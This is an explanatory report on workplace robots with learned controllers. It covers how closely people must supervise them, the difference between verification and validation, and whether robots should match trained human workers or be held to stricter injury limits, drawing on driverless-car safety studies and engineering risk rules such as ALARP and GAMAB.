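# How much human supervision robots at work need, and how to verify that they perform

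## Robots at work and the people who supervise them

A workplace robot is a machine that moves objects, or itself, under software control and does part of a job that a person would otherwise do. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards for industry, recognises two broad kinds. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that compiles the industry's statistics, repeats ISO's definitions in *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). An industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", which in practice is usually a jointed arm on a fixed base. A service robot "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", a category that includes most other robots, from floor cleaners to the vehicles that carry goods through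 a warehouse.

Few of these machines work entirely alone. Someone starts them, frees them when they jam and is accountable for what they do. The supervisor is the person responsible for watching, helping or stopping one or more robots, on site or remotely. The amount of attention a robot needs from its supervisor depends a good deal on what produces its movements.

### What drives the robot

For most of the history of factory robots, programmers have written out each movement: go to this point, close the gripper, lift, turn, release. The arm repeats the list precisely all day, provided that the parts arrive in the programmed positions, and engineers build fixtures and guides to put them there. If a part is five centimetres too far to the left, the gripper misses it unless the programmer wrote a branch for that case.

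A person can also control the robot by teleoperation, which means making the decisions and steering it from a distance in real time, typically by watching through its cameras and moving hand controllers that its arms follow. Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* that most physical automation in factories and logistics is either teleoperated or follows a laborious fixed program, and that neither should be called "autonomous".

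The newer way is to use a learned controller, which is software trained on data to turn sensor readings into movements. It is usually a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate an output from an input. The input consists of camera images, joint positions and often an instruction in words, such as "put the red box in the bin". The output is the next short stretch of motion. In the most common kind of training, engineers take recordings of a person operating a robot arm and gradually adjust the weights until the network's output comes close to what the person did.

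The controller then runs on the robot in a loop, which *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes in detail. The sensors capture part of the scene, the controller selects an action, the action changes the scene, and the sensors read the changed scene as the next input. Such a controller can handle cases nobody programmed it for, such as a crumpled bag or a leaning box. Many robots mix the methods. A programmed path may carry the arm between two bins while a learned component chooses where to grip, and a person may take over when the grip fails.

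### Why a learned controller is harder to check

If a conventionally programmed robot arm passes too close to a post, an inspector can find the line of code that sends it there, and a programmer can change it. A learned controller cannot be checked this way, because no single weight stands for a rule such as "do not squeeze cartons". In *top 5 global robotics trends 2026*, the IFR says that even the developers of such "black box" models may be unable to explain a result, and it expects testing, validation and human oversight to become more complex and more necessary.

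Failures are harder to trace for the same reason. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The record shows that the grasp failed, but not whether the robot had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chose the wrong grip for that cup, or moved its arm too late.

There is a deeper difficulty, which is to say what correct behaviour would be. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey of attempts to prove learned controllers correct, puts what such a proof must establish into one form, which in symbols is roughly

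$$\text{for every } s_0 \in I:\quad \tau(\pi, s_0) \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

Here $I$ is a set of starting situations, $\pi$ is the controller, $\tau$ is everything that happens when the controller acts in its environment from the start $s_0$, and $\varphi$ is the specification, a precise statement of what must or must never happen. For a welding arm whose fixture holds every car door in one position, $I$ is tiny and $\varphi$ can be a list of coordinates with tolerances. For an arm that empties a bin of mixed parcels, $I$ contains every heap that might arrive, and $\varphi$ has to state, in terms a computer can test, what "picked up without damage" means for a padded envelope, a carton and a sack of dog food. Engineers often turn to learning for jobs whose rules they could not write down, so the specifications for those jobs are probably hard to write too.

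The robot's behaviour also varies from one run to the next. Even if someone puts the same bin on the same mark twice, the light, the camera noise and the computer's timing will differ slightly. Since every action alters the next input, a slight difference can lead to a different grip. Many learned controllers also deliberately use randomness when generating each movement. One good demonstration therefore shows that the robot can succeed, but is very little evidence of how often it will.

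A learned controller need not keep learning while it works, though people often assume it must. Gao and colleagues explain that new observations change a running robot's next action but need not change its weights. They describe training as a separate process that produces new weights from recorded experience, and say that new weights require validation before anyone releases them to a robot. Retraining meant to stop the robot crushing cartons may also change how it handles bags, so test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. Behaviour can change even when the weights are fixed, because some robots keep a memory of past events that affects later decisions.

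### Where robots work in 2026

Factory arms are by far the best-documented robots. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, a record 5 million were in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. China installed 354,000 of them (59%), and the United States came second with almost 38,500. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. The classic arm follows a programmed path behind a fence to weld, paint or load a machine, and people enter the fenced area only when it has stopped.

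Warehouse vehicles are the largest group of professional service robots. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Actual sales are probably higher, because the figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. ITPro reports that by June 2024 the logistics company DHL had passed 500 million "picks" (items taken from a shelf for an order) with vehicles from the manufacturer Locus Robotics. The count has since passed one billion, according to ITZine's *Роботы DHL выполнили миллиард операций по подбору товаров на складах*. The vehicle usually finds its way to the right rack and a person takes the item and puts it on board, according to DC Velocity's *Human workers take on new roles in a world of warehouse robots*,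 so the count does not measure grasps by robots.

Arms that pick parcels or single goods out of a mixed heap are a harder case. Because no two heaps are alike, a fixed path is useless and a learned controller is attractive. IFR's headline totals classify robots by type and use, not by control software, so they do not show how many arms of this or any other kind run on learned controllers.

Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, get most of the attention but make up a very small part of the total. IFR counts about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025 and says they are intended for commercial and professional use. But in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many of them were not doing productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies that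 use them to generate training data. Carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or double-digit numbers of robots in a plant. BMW's factory in Spartanburg is one test site, and Jack Ewing reports in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) that experts doubt the promised gains in efficiency.

The Shanghai company AgiBot says that it had built 15,000 humanoids by June 2026, and that eight of them worked around the clock from 23 to 28 June on a tablet-computer line in Nanchang, loading, unloading and transferring material. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) repeats these claims, along with a claimed perfect score at telling good products from bad, but does not mention how many people stood by to help. This number matters because, according to IFR, current humanoid applications often require human teleoperation.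 In May, IFR wrote that it did not expect mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose factory helpers in the near or medium term.

### One working day

Suppose a robot arm moves 60 totes (plastic bins for carrying warehouse goods) an hour from one conveyor to another, and a person needs two minutes to clear each failure. Both figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

A technician works near the robot's cell, the fenced area that holds the arm and its conveyors. A loose strap on a tote can catch in the gripper and stop the arm. The technician then opens the gate, which keeps the arm from moving while she frees the strap and straightens the tote. Afterward she closes the gate and presses reset. If one tote in 20 has a problem like this, she does this three times an hour, which takes six minutes in total. DC Velocity compares this kind of work to clearing paper jams from a printer that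 otherwise runs by itself.

Around ten, a parcel-picking arm at another site fails twice to lift a flat envelope and sends a request for help. A remote helper, perhaps in another city, looks at the arm's camera image and clicks on a spot where the suction cup could hold. She chooses only the grip point, which the controller could not determine, and the arm does the rest without her steering it. Her next request comes from a different building.

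Fernando Flores pours coffee with a set of mechanical arms at Encord, a San Francisco startup. Sensors on his own hands and arms control the mechanical ones, which lift the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. He then empties the mug by hand and starts again, hundreds of times, occasionally moving the mug or changing what is on the counter. He told the Los Angeles Times that he can spend eight hours a day on the same cup. Encord sells the recordings for up to $1,000 an hour to robot makers, who use them to train learned controllers.

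His trade is growing because the internet had plenty of text for training language models but few records of how hard to grip a door handle. Video of people doing chores helps, but it does not capture the forces involved. Tutor Intelligence, a company in Watertown, Massachusetts, has set up 100 robots solely to collect movement data, with operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines.

When Flores spills, he deletes the record. That makes sense if the aim is to teach good pouring, but nobody can tell from the remaining records how often the task goes wrong. A controller trained only on them will also have had few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

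Producing training data and doing the job already overlap. Gatsby, a San Francisco cleaning service, recently had a humanoid clean a home in the United States while a person in Mexico steered it. Someone watching the robot at the kitchen sink could not have told from its movements whether software or a person was controlling it. Gatsby's co-founder counts the training that the company gains as a benefit of starting early. Encord plans its own teleoperation centre for what its co-founder Ulrik Hansen calls "exception handling" when robots get things wrong.

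### Intervention, verification and validation

The Gatsby cleaning was teleoperated from start to finish. Intervention is a broader category that covers any act by a person that changes, corrects or completes what the robot was doing. It includes the technician's two minutes with the strap, the helper's single click, and an elbow nudge from a passing colleague who sees a tote about to tip, even though no log will record the nudge.

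Verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that the robot meets its stated requirements. Suppose the requirements for the tote robot are 60 totes an hour and no more than a certain number of drops. An engineer can verify that the robot meets them by running it for a week, counting the totes and drops, and comparing the counts with the requirements.

Validation means showing that the stated requirements are the right ones for the job. Suppose the robot passes that week's test, but the packers at the end of the line complain that half the totes arrive with the label facing away from them and have to be turned by hand. The robot met the requirements, but they left out which way the label should face. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a robot told to wash a cup. It can carry out every motion successfully and still leave the cup dirty if nobody has defined cleanliness as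 something to check.

Robot-learning researchers use the word "verifier" more loosely than engineers use "verification". *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 works, defines a verifier as any component that takes in a situation and a goal and judges the robot's behaviour. Some verifiers assess the whole movement, some assess only the final state, and some rely on the controller's own signals of uncertainty. Developers use these judgements to filter training data or to choose between possible actions. Having such a verifier does not mean that a robot has passed verification in the engineer's sense.

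### Good work, safe work and unaided work

The claims that a robot does its task well, hurts nobody, and needs no help each require separate evidence, but people often combine them. Gao and colleagues likewise distinguish safety and autonomy from robustness (maintaining performance when conditions change) and from efficiency.

The tote robot could do well on safety, output or independence and still do badly on another. It could place every tote perfectly but swing through a space where people walk, or injure no one but move only ten totes an hour because it stops at the slightest doubt. Its output could look flawless because a technician rescues it three times an hour. It could also go a whole shift without help because nobody sees the totes it drops behind the conveyor. Improving one measure can also worsen another. Gao and colleagues observe that fewer interventions may save money, but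 that withholding help the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

### The decisions, in order

Whoever has to say whether such a robot may work, and how closely a person must watch it, faces these decisions, and the later ones lean on the earlier:

1. Whether the robot must be faultless, or only as good as the people who do the job now.
2. How well those people really do it, and how often the robot may fail in each particular way. A dropped tote and a crushed hand cannot share one limit.
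3. What will protect people nearby when the task software does the wrong thing.
4. How many trials to run before the robot starts work, and what simulation, mathematical proof and a written safety argument can add to them.
5. How closely to supervise, on a scale that runs from a person commanding every movement to a person reading the records afterwards.
6. How many robots to give one supervisor, and how to make sure that this person notices a failure in time to do something about it.
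7. What the records from daily service have to show before anyone loosens the supervision, and what should make them tighten it again.

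## Choosing the standard: faultless work or parity with human workers

Suppose the tote robot drops one tote in 500, or about one per shift at 60 totes an hour, and the people who did the job before it dropped totes at the same rate. One manager may say the robot is ready, because nobody dismissed those people for the same record. Another may say that a machine should not drop totes at all, and that its maker should repair a known fault before the robot starts work.

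The manager who would start now is applying parity: performance no worse than the human baseline, within a stated margin. The human baseline is the measured error rate, injury rate and speed of people doing the same job in the same conditions. If $r_R$ is the robot's rate for one kind of failure, $r_H$ is the human rate for the same kind and $m$ is the margin, the two managers' standards are

$$\text{parity: } r_R \le r_H + m \qquad\qquad \text{faultlessness: } r_R = 0$$

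Many standards are possible between faultless work and parity with human workers, and some people argue for one below parity. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars, because regulators and researchers have argued about the same choice for them for a decade. Cars move at speed among strangers and can't be fenced off, so results from the road apply only partly to warehouses.

### The arguments for parity

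The simplest argument for parity is consistency. Employers already accept some rate of error from the people who work for them. If a robot's errors do the same harm at the same rate, an employer who accepts the people has no grounds for refusing the robot. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, an association of American state road-safety offices, makes this argument about cars in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says that people have expected driverless vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with its many deaths.

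The argument for parity rests on a weak premise, that equal error rates mean equal harm. A person who drops a tote usually notices, picks it up and tells someone if the contents broke. A robot that cannot sense the drop carries on, and the tote may lie behind the conveyor until evening. Employers also probably never judged the human error rate acceptable, since for most of history they had no alternative to it. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site about streets and transport, raised this objection in a headline about good results for driverless cars, calling the human safety bar "way too low".

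Another argument is that waiting does harm, because refusing a robot that does slightly better than people leaves people doing the work and having accidents. RAND, an American research institute, made an early version of this argument in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), when about 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads. A year later, RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published the first worked model of the argument in *The Enemy of Good*.

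Their model projects road deaths with and without driverless cars and counts the difference as lives saved. Reduced to its core, the calculation for a year $t$ is roughly

$$\text{lives saved}_t \approx D_t \times a_t \times b_t$$

where $D_t$ is the number of deaths there would be without driverless cars, $a_t$ is the share of all miles that those cars drive, and $b_t$ is the fraction by which they are safer than the cars they replace. Waiting for near perfection means that $a_t$ is zero for years, in exchange for a higher $b_t$ at the start. The full version has more moving parts. In their documentation of it, Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list among others the effect of the cars on how much people travel and whether cars already sold can receive later improvements.

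RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. In the second, cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and reach 80% of miles in 30 years. The first scenario saves 1.1 million American lives by 2070, and the second saves 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro at the time, and says that he had no influence on the work.

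These totals support parity less clearly than they appear to. At exact parity $b_t$ is zero, so releasing the cars saves nobody at first, and the whole benefit comes from the assumption that cars on the road improve faster than cars in testing. That may be true of a fleet whose maker collects data from every mile, but it is not true of a warehouse arm whose controller nobody retrains. Kalra herself puts the right answer above parity, "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than caution would.

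Data from real driverless cars have since replaced some of the assumptions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, over about 50 million miles with no driver between 2021 and 2024. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo itself claims 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse over 270 million miles up to June 2026.

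So a machine can do far better than the average driver, at least on some roads. The comparison left out motorways, where Waymo did not drive at the time, and the cars keep to city streets that the company has mapped (Quartz, 2026). IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. The results also provide little evidence on whether releasing a car that is only 10% safer would have been wise, because this fleet was much safer than that.

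The last argument for parity is that nobody could ever confirm faultlessness by testing. A test has a finite number of trials, and a clean result is compatible with a small failure rate. A robot that drops one tote in 10,000 will get through a test of 1,000 totes without a drop about nine times in ten. Someone who insists on demonstrated faultlessness has therefore set a standard that no robot can pass, however good it is. ("Testing by repeated trials" covers how many trials show how much.)

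Parity runs into the same difficulty where people rarely fail. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, sets no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results. Some kinds of failure, however, can be ruled out without statistics. No amount of testing can make it certain that a robot arm will never drop a tote, but if an engineer bolts the arm where it cannot reach the walkway, it cannot hit anyone there.

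### Why matching people may not be enough

Parity compares averages, and robots that run the same software can have a good average and a terrible Tuesday. Take 100 robots, each with a 1% chance of stopping in any given hour. If the failures are unrelated, about one robot stops per hour, and more than five stop in the same hour less than once in 1,000 hours. A technician who needs two minutes for each has no trouble. If the failures all come from one shared fault, nothing happens for 99 hours on average, and then 100 robots stop at once and leave more than three hours of work. In general, for $n$ robots with failure probability $p$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance of the number that fail is

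$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average, $np$, does not contain $\rho$ at all, so a comparison of averages cannot reveal the problem.

More than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic one evening in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports no injuries and gives no cause beyond the police's phrase "system malfunction". One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

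The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is more instructive, because the software was working as Waymo intended. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, yet some froze and blocked traffic. The power cut prompted so many requests for confirmation at once that Waymo could not keep up, Smart Cities Dive reports, and the company ordered the fleet to pull over.

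Anyone who adopts parity for a fleet also needs a limit on how many robots may fail at once, based on how many people are there to deal with them. Defenders of parity can fairly answer that robots with shared software can be repaired together. Waymo responded to the power cut with an update for every car, whereas forklift drivers don't all learn overnight from one driver's mistake. Defenders can also fairly say that people sometimes fail together, in a heatwave or after a badly written instruction. But neither point helps the staff while they are dealing with many failed robots.

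Another objection is that robots make unfamiliar mistakes. People who work side by side protect themselves partly by noticing when a colleague is tired or about to step back without looking. If a robot fails where no person would, the people near it have no such warning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, illustrates how different the pattern of failures can be. It compares 828 crashes of automated vehicles in the United States with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human drivers, and most of the comparisons use only the driverless cases. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half that among human drivers. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary at impact 65% of the time, against 6% for human-driven cars.

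A robot that behaves differently from a human is not necessarily worse. Jang finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two were equally common. Yet according to the abstract of IIHS's *Rise of the machines*, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into human-driven ones. This suggests that even if the cars brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, their behaviour did not, overall, raise the rate of this kind of crash. Whether the same is true of a robot arm working near packers is an open question, but a site can reduce the risk by making the robot's movements more regular than its task requires.

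The next argument for strictness is that imposing a risk on someone without their consent takes more justification than taking the risk oneself. A packer whose station is next to the new robot did not choose it, and her employer gets the savings. One reply is that she did not choose the forklift driver either, and has little to complain about if the robot is less dangerous than what was there before. I think that reply succeeds only if her own risk fell, not just the site's average.

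Average risk can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 10 injuries a year among the people who lift totes and one among its technicians. After robots arrive, the remaining lifters have four injuries and the technicians, who now reach into cells several times an hour, have three. The total has fallen from 11 to seven, but the technicians' injuries have tripled. The Department for Transport's draft principles for the road rule out any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A company can check for such an increase by counting each group separately, as Waymo does in its own figures, which show fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike. A rule that nobody's risk may rise at all would go too far, because it would forbid the robots in the example even if one extra interlock on the gate would protect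 the technicians. In that case, their injuries are a reason to fit the interlock rather than to reject the robots.

The remaining objection is that people know whom to hold to account when a worker carelessly injures a colleague, but when a learned controller does it, the maker, the installer, the employer and the supervisor can each blame another. The solution is to name the responsible party in advance. A lower failure rate doesn't solve the problem, because the same dispute follows an injury whether the robot injures someone once in ten years or every month. In Britain's planned system for driverless vehicles, for example, a licensed operator has general responsibility for problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. A site manager can demand the same clarity in the purchase contract, whichever performance standard applies.

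### When less than parity will do

A robot that does a task worse than a person would can still be justified if the job harms the people who do it or if nobody will take it. A clumsy robot in a tank full of fumes should be compared with a person breathing those fumes, and a slow robot on an unfilled night shift with the work not getting done, rather than with a skilled, healthy worker. The earlier argument about what is lost by waiting applies here too.

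The running example shows its limit. Suppose the tote robot works in a room with toxic dust and one tote in 20 jams. A person doing the job by hand would be in the dust for the full hour. With the robot, a technician goes in three times an hour for two minutes each time, so exposure falls by nine tenths. But if those six minutes are more than ten times as dangerous per minute as ordinary work in the room, perhaps because the technician has to reach past a jammed arm under tension, the safety gain is lost. The claim that nobody is available also deserves some suspicion, since it can mean that nobody is available at the wage on offer. Even a real labour shortage gives the packer at the next station no reason to accept a greater chance of injury.

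### Which human?

"As good as a person" could mean as good as the average person, a trained and attentive one, or the best. When the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, reviewed driverless vehicles, they asked the public about three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that.

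The difference is large because the average includes people at their worst. As the Department for Transport points out, average drivers include those who are drunk, distracted or careless, so a careful and competent driver is a higher standard. The same is true of a warehouse, where the average takes in the new starter's first morning and everybody's last hour. If people on average drop one tote in 300, trained people who are paying attention drop one in 500, and the best drops one in 2,000, a robot that drops one in 400 passes against the average and fails against the other two. (These rates are invented too. "Measuring human workers and setting the acceptance limits" deals with real ones.)

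A comparison with human workers also depends on the equipment those workers use. The human drivers in crash statistics often have old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that checked whether this matters, using 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the whole driving population, and 86% and 90% fewer than people in the newest cars with modern driver assistance. The gap was so wide that the choice of comparison group hardly mattered, but it could decide the result for a robot close to parity. The fair comparison for a picking arm is a person with a good lifting aid and decent light.

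For most jobs, the best standard seems to be a trained and attentive worker. Employers already expect this level of work from people, so it is not a special demand on the robot. It also doesn't lower the bar to allow for human mistakes that better shift schedules would prevent. A standard based on the best worker would compare the robot with someone the employer cannot hire for every shift.

Such a worker is hard to measure. Crash records do not show which drivers were careful, so the department proposes to judge vehicles by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. It reports that the Dutch vehicle authority defines the careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Measurement is easier in a warehouse, where the operator can choose trained people, give them normal breaks and count the results.

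### Legal and engineering formulas for acceptable risk

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The draft principles of June 2026 set matching those drivers as the minimum. The government believes a higher standard would delay the vehicles and their benefits, and that nobody has defined one that can be measured. It also considers zero collisions an unrealistic expectation.

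Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote rules for the transport ministry. Their central idea is a positive balance of risks, which iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises as meaning that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission also said that a vehicle forced to choose should damage property rather than injure a person.

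Two older rules come from engineering. Under the first, an employer must reduce a risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The rule grew out of British workplace law, including a court case of 1949 about a coal mine, and industries such as rail and nuclear power later built it into their own practice. In effect, a precaution is due unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it prevents:

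$$\text{adopt the precaution unless}\quad C > g \times \Delta N \times V$$

where $C$ is the cost, $\Delta N$ is the expected number of injuries it prevents, $V$ is the value placed on preventing one, and $g$ is a factor greater than 1 that tilts the balance towards safety. Say a guard costs £60,000 and, over ten years, lowers the yearly chance of a crushed hand from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It prevents 0.09 injuries. At £500,000 each that is worth £45,000, less than the guard costs, but £60,000 is not grossly more than £45,000, so the employer should fit it.

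The second is the French railway rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the equivalent existing one. This is also a parity standard, but it compares a new railway system with an existing one instead of a robot with a worker. If the old production line crushed a hand once in 50 years at each station and the robot does so once in 100, the robot satisfies GAMAB without the £60,000 guard, though ALARP still requires the guard.

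| Formula | Where it comes from | What the new system is compared with | Is exact parity with people enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent driver | British road law | A trained, attentive driver | Only if the people compared are careful ones |
| Positive balance of risks | German road ethics | Human drivers in general | No, accidents must fall |
| ALARP | British workplace law | The cost of the next precaution | No, if a reasonable precaution remains |
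| GAMAB | French railways | The existing system as a whole | Yes |

Of the four, only ALARP was made for workplaces. The road and rail formulas, however sensible they sound, apply to a robot arm only by analogy. The word "overall" in GAMAB is a further weakness because it lets an improvement in one place offset a deterioration in another, and the technicians with three injuries a year bear that deterioration.

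### What people demand and what they have reason to demand

Surveys and experiments suggest that many people want far more than parity. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from human-driven vehicles and others the risk from self-driving ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

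People also forgive machines' mistakes less readily than those of other people. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey report five studies in which participants chose whether a statistical model's or a person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Before choosing, participants watched the model make forecasts, the person, both or neither. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, trusted it less and chose it less often, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The size of the effect may well differ around real robots, because these were forecasts on a screen and nobody could get hurt.

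Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved in workplace safety* describes an experiment by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan (2019). Their 164 participants read about failures in teams of people and robots and divided the blame among the worker, the robot and the surroundings. If the worker was operating the robot, they mostly blamed the worker. If the robot was autonomous and the worker only monitored it, they usually blamed the robot, according to NC State, the university where Gillan teaches. The trade magazine ISHN reports a smaller effect, with the autonomous robot getting almost as much blame as the human. In both accounts, calling a robot autonomous moves blame away from the people around it. That may suit employers, which is a good reason to write down who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

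None of this shows which standard is right. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* gave up money by choosing the worse forecaster. Requiring a hundredfold improvement before use would keep people in the more dangerous system until that improvement was achieved. Opinions also change with the wording. In six workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned, people grew more favourable to the careful and competent driver as a benchmark once they understood that it was higher than the average. In an earlier British consultation, 56% favoured that standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

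Still, part of the demand is reasonable. A person who makes a mistake may take more care next time, while a fixed controller is likely to repeat its mistake when given similar input, so one error by a robot can be evidence of many to come. When robots share a program, their failures come in clusters. The measured rate may also be wrong, especially in the first months. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% *higher* than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this rests on about 555,000 miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about two reportable crashes, so one crash more or fewer would change the result greatly. These are reasons to set the permitted rate below the human rate, by a margin that reflects the uncertainty and shrinks as evidence accumulates, but not by a factor of a hundred chosen because it feels safe.

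Unreasonable demands can still have real effects. If the packers refuse to work near the robot after one frightening swing of its arm, the project may end, regardless of the injury statistics. A manager should treat this as a practical risk, show people the records, and ask them early what worries them.

### Parity for task errors, a strict limit for injury

A natural compromise is to require parity with human workers for errors that people can put right, and to set a strict absolute limit on injuries. This suits the tote robot well, because a dropped tote takes a few minutes to deal with and the robot's owner can weigh that time against wages. If the owner will pay for three interventions an hour, nobody else has much reason to object, so parity is a sensible default here and the owner may accept worse performance.

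The compromise has to sort errors by their consequences. A pharmacy robot that puts the wrong medicine in a tote has made a picking error, but the patient who takes it may die. A dropped tote can injure someone's foot. An error is therefore recoverable only if someone will find it and undo it, at a known cost, before it hurts anybody. A drop behind the conveyor that no sensor detects does not count as recoverable until someone adds a sensor.

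The strict limit also needs a second condition. Suppose it allows one serious injury per million hours. If people doing the job suffer 0.2, a robot could meet the limit and still be five times as dangerous as the old arrangement. The rule should be the stricter of the two,

$$i_R \le \min(L,\; i_H)$$

where $i_R$ is the injury rate with the robot, $L$ is the absolute limit and $i_H$ is the human baseline. It should count everyone on the site and apply to each group as well as to the total.

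Kalra and Groves would object in the reverse case, where the robot is safer than people but misses the limit. If people suffer four injuries per million hours and the robot causes two, enforcing a limit of one keeps the more dangerous arrangement in place. This is a serious objection for cars, because crash prevention depends mostly on the driving software, which takes years to improve. A robot arm is usually different. Its safety functions, the parts that prevent injury separately from the task software, can be a fence, a gate switch that stops the arm, or a lower speed when someone comes near. A site that misses the limit can often add one of these within weeks, without waiting for a better learned controller, though the arm will then handle fewer totes per hour. ("Protecting people near the robot: safety functions, standards and law" gives the numerical limits that such functions have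 to meet.) If no such measure exists and the old job is more dangerous, there is a strong case for an exception with a fixed end date.

This answer assumes that the robot can stop safely, as an arm on a fixed base usually can. The passengers on the ring road in Wuhan were in danger because their taxi had stopped. A humanoid carrying a crate cannot safely cut the power to its legs, because it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. For machines like these, preventing injuries depends partly on the same kind of learned software that does the task. This makes a strict injury limit much harder to meet and harder to verify, so the case for letting them work close to people on parity alone is the weakest.

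## Measuring human workers and setting the acceptance limits

A standard such as "as good as a trained, attentive worker" needs numbers before anyone can test a robot against it. Someone has to measure how people perform now, decide which failures matter, and set an acceptance limit for each kind of failure, which is the highest rate of that failure at which the robot may work.

### What counts as a finished job, and as a failure

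The unit of work should be a finished job, left in the state the next person needs. For the tote robot, that is a tote upright on the second conveyor with its label facing the packers. Grasps and movements are easier to log, but a robot can make many of them without finishing a job.

The hours used to calculate output need a definition too. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot maker Figure says its humanoid loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in more than 1,250 hours. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* puts the rate at just under 72 parts an hour. Yet the required cycle was 84 seconds for three parts, or about 129 an hour. The robot may have been slow, or it may have spent much of its time waiting for the welding line. A site can tell which if it records output both per hour of the shift and per hour of actual running.

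AgiBot has proposed a unit called Worken, which PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes as the number of active robots multiplied by the hours each works autonomously and by their output relative to a task benchmark. Ten robots working autonomously for 20 hours each at 40% of the benchmark would score 80. The score is more informative than a count of robots shipped, but it depends on who sets the benchmark and omits the cost of failures.

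Failures differ mainly in what happens next:

- The robot recovers alone, for example by trying the grip again.
- A person must help.
- Goods or equipment are damaged.
- Someone is hurt.

Each event belongs in the most serious class it reaches.

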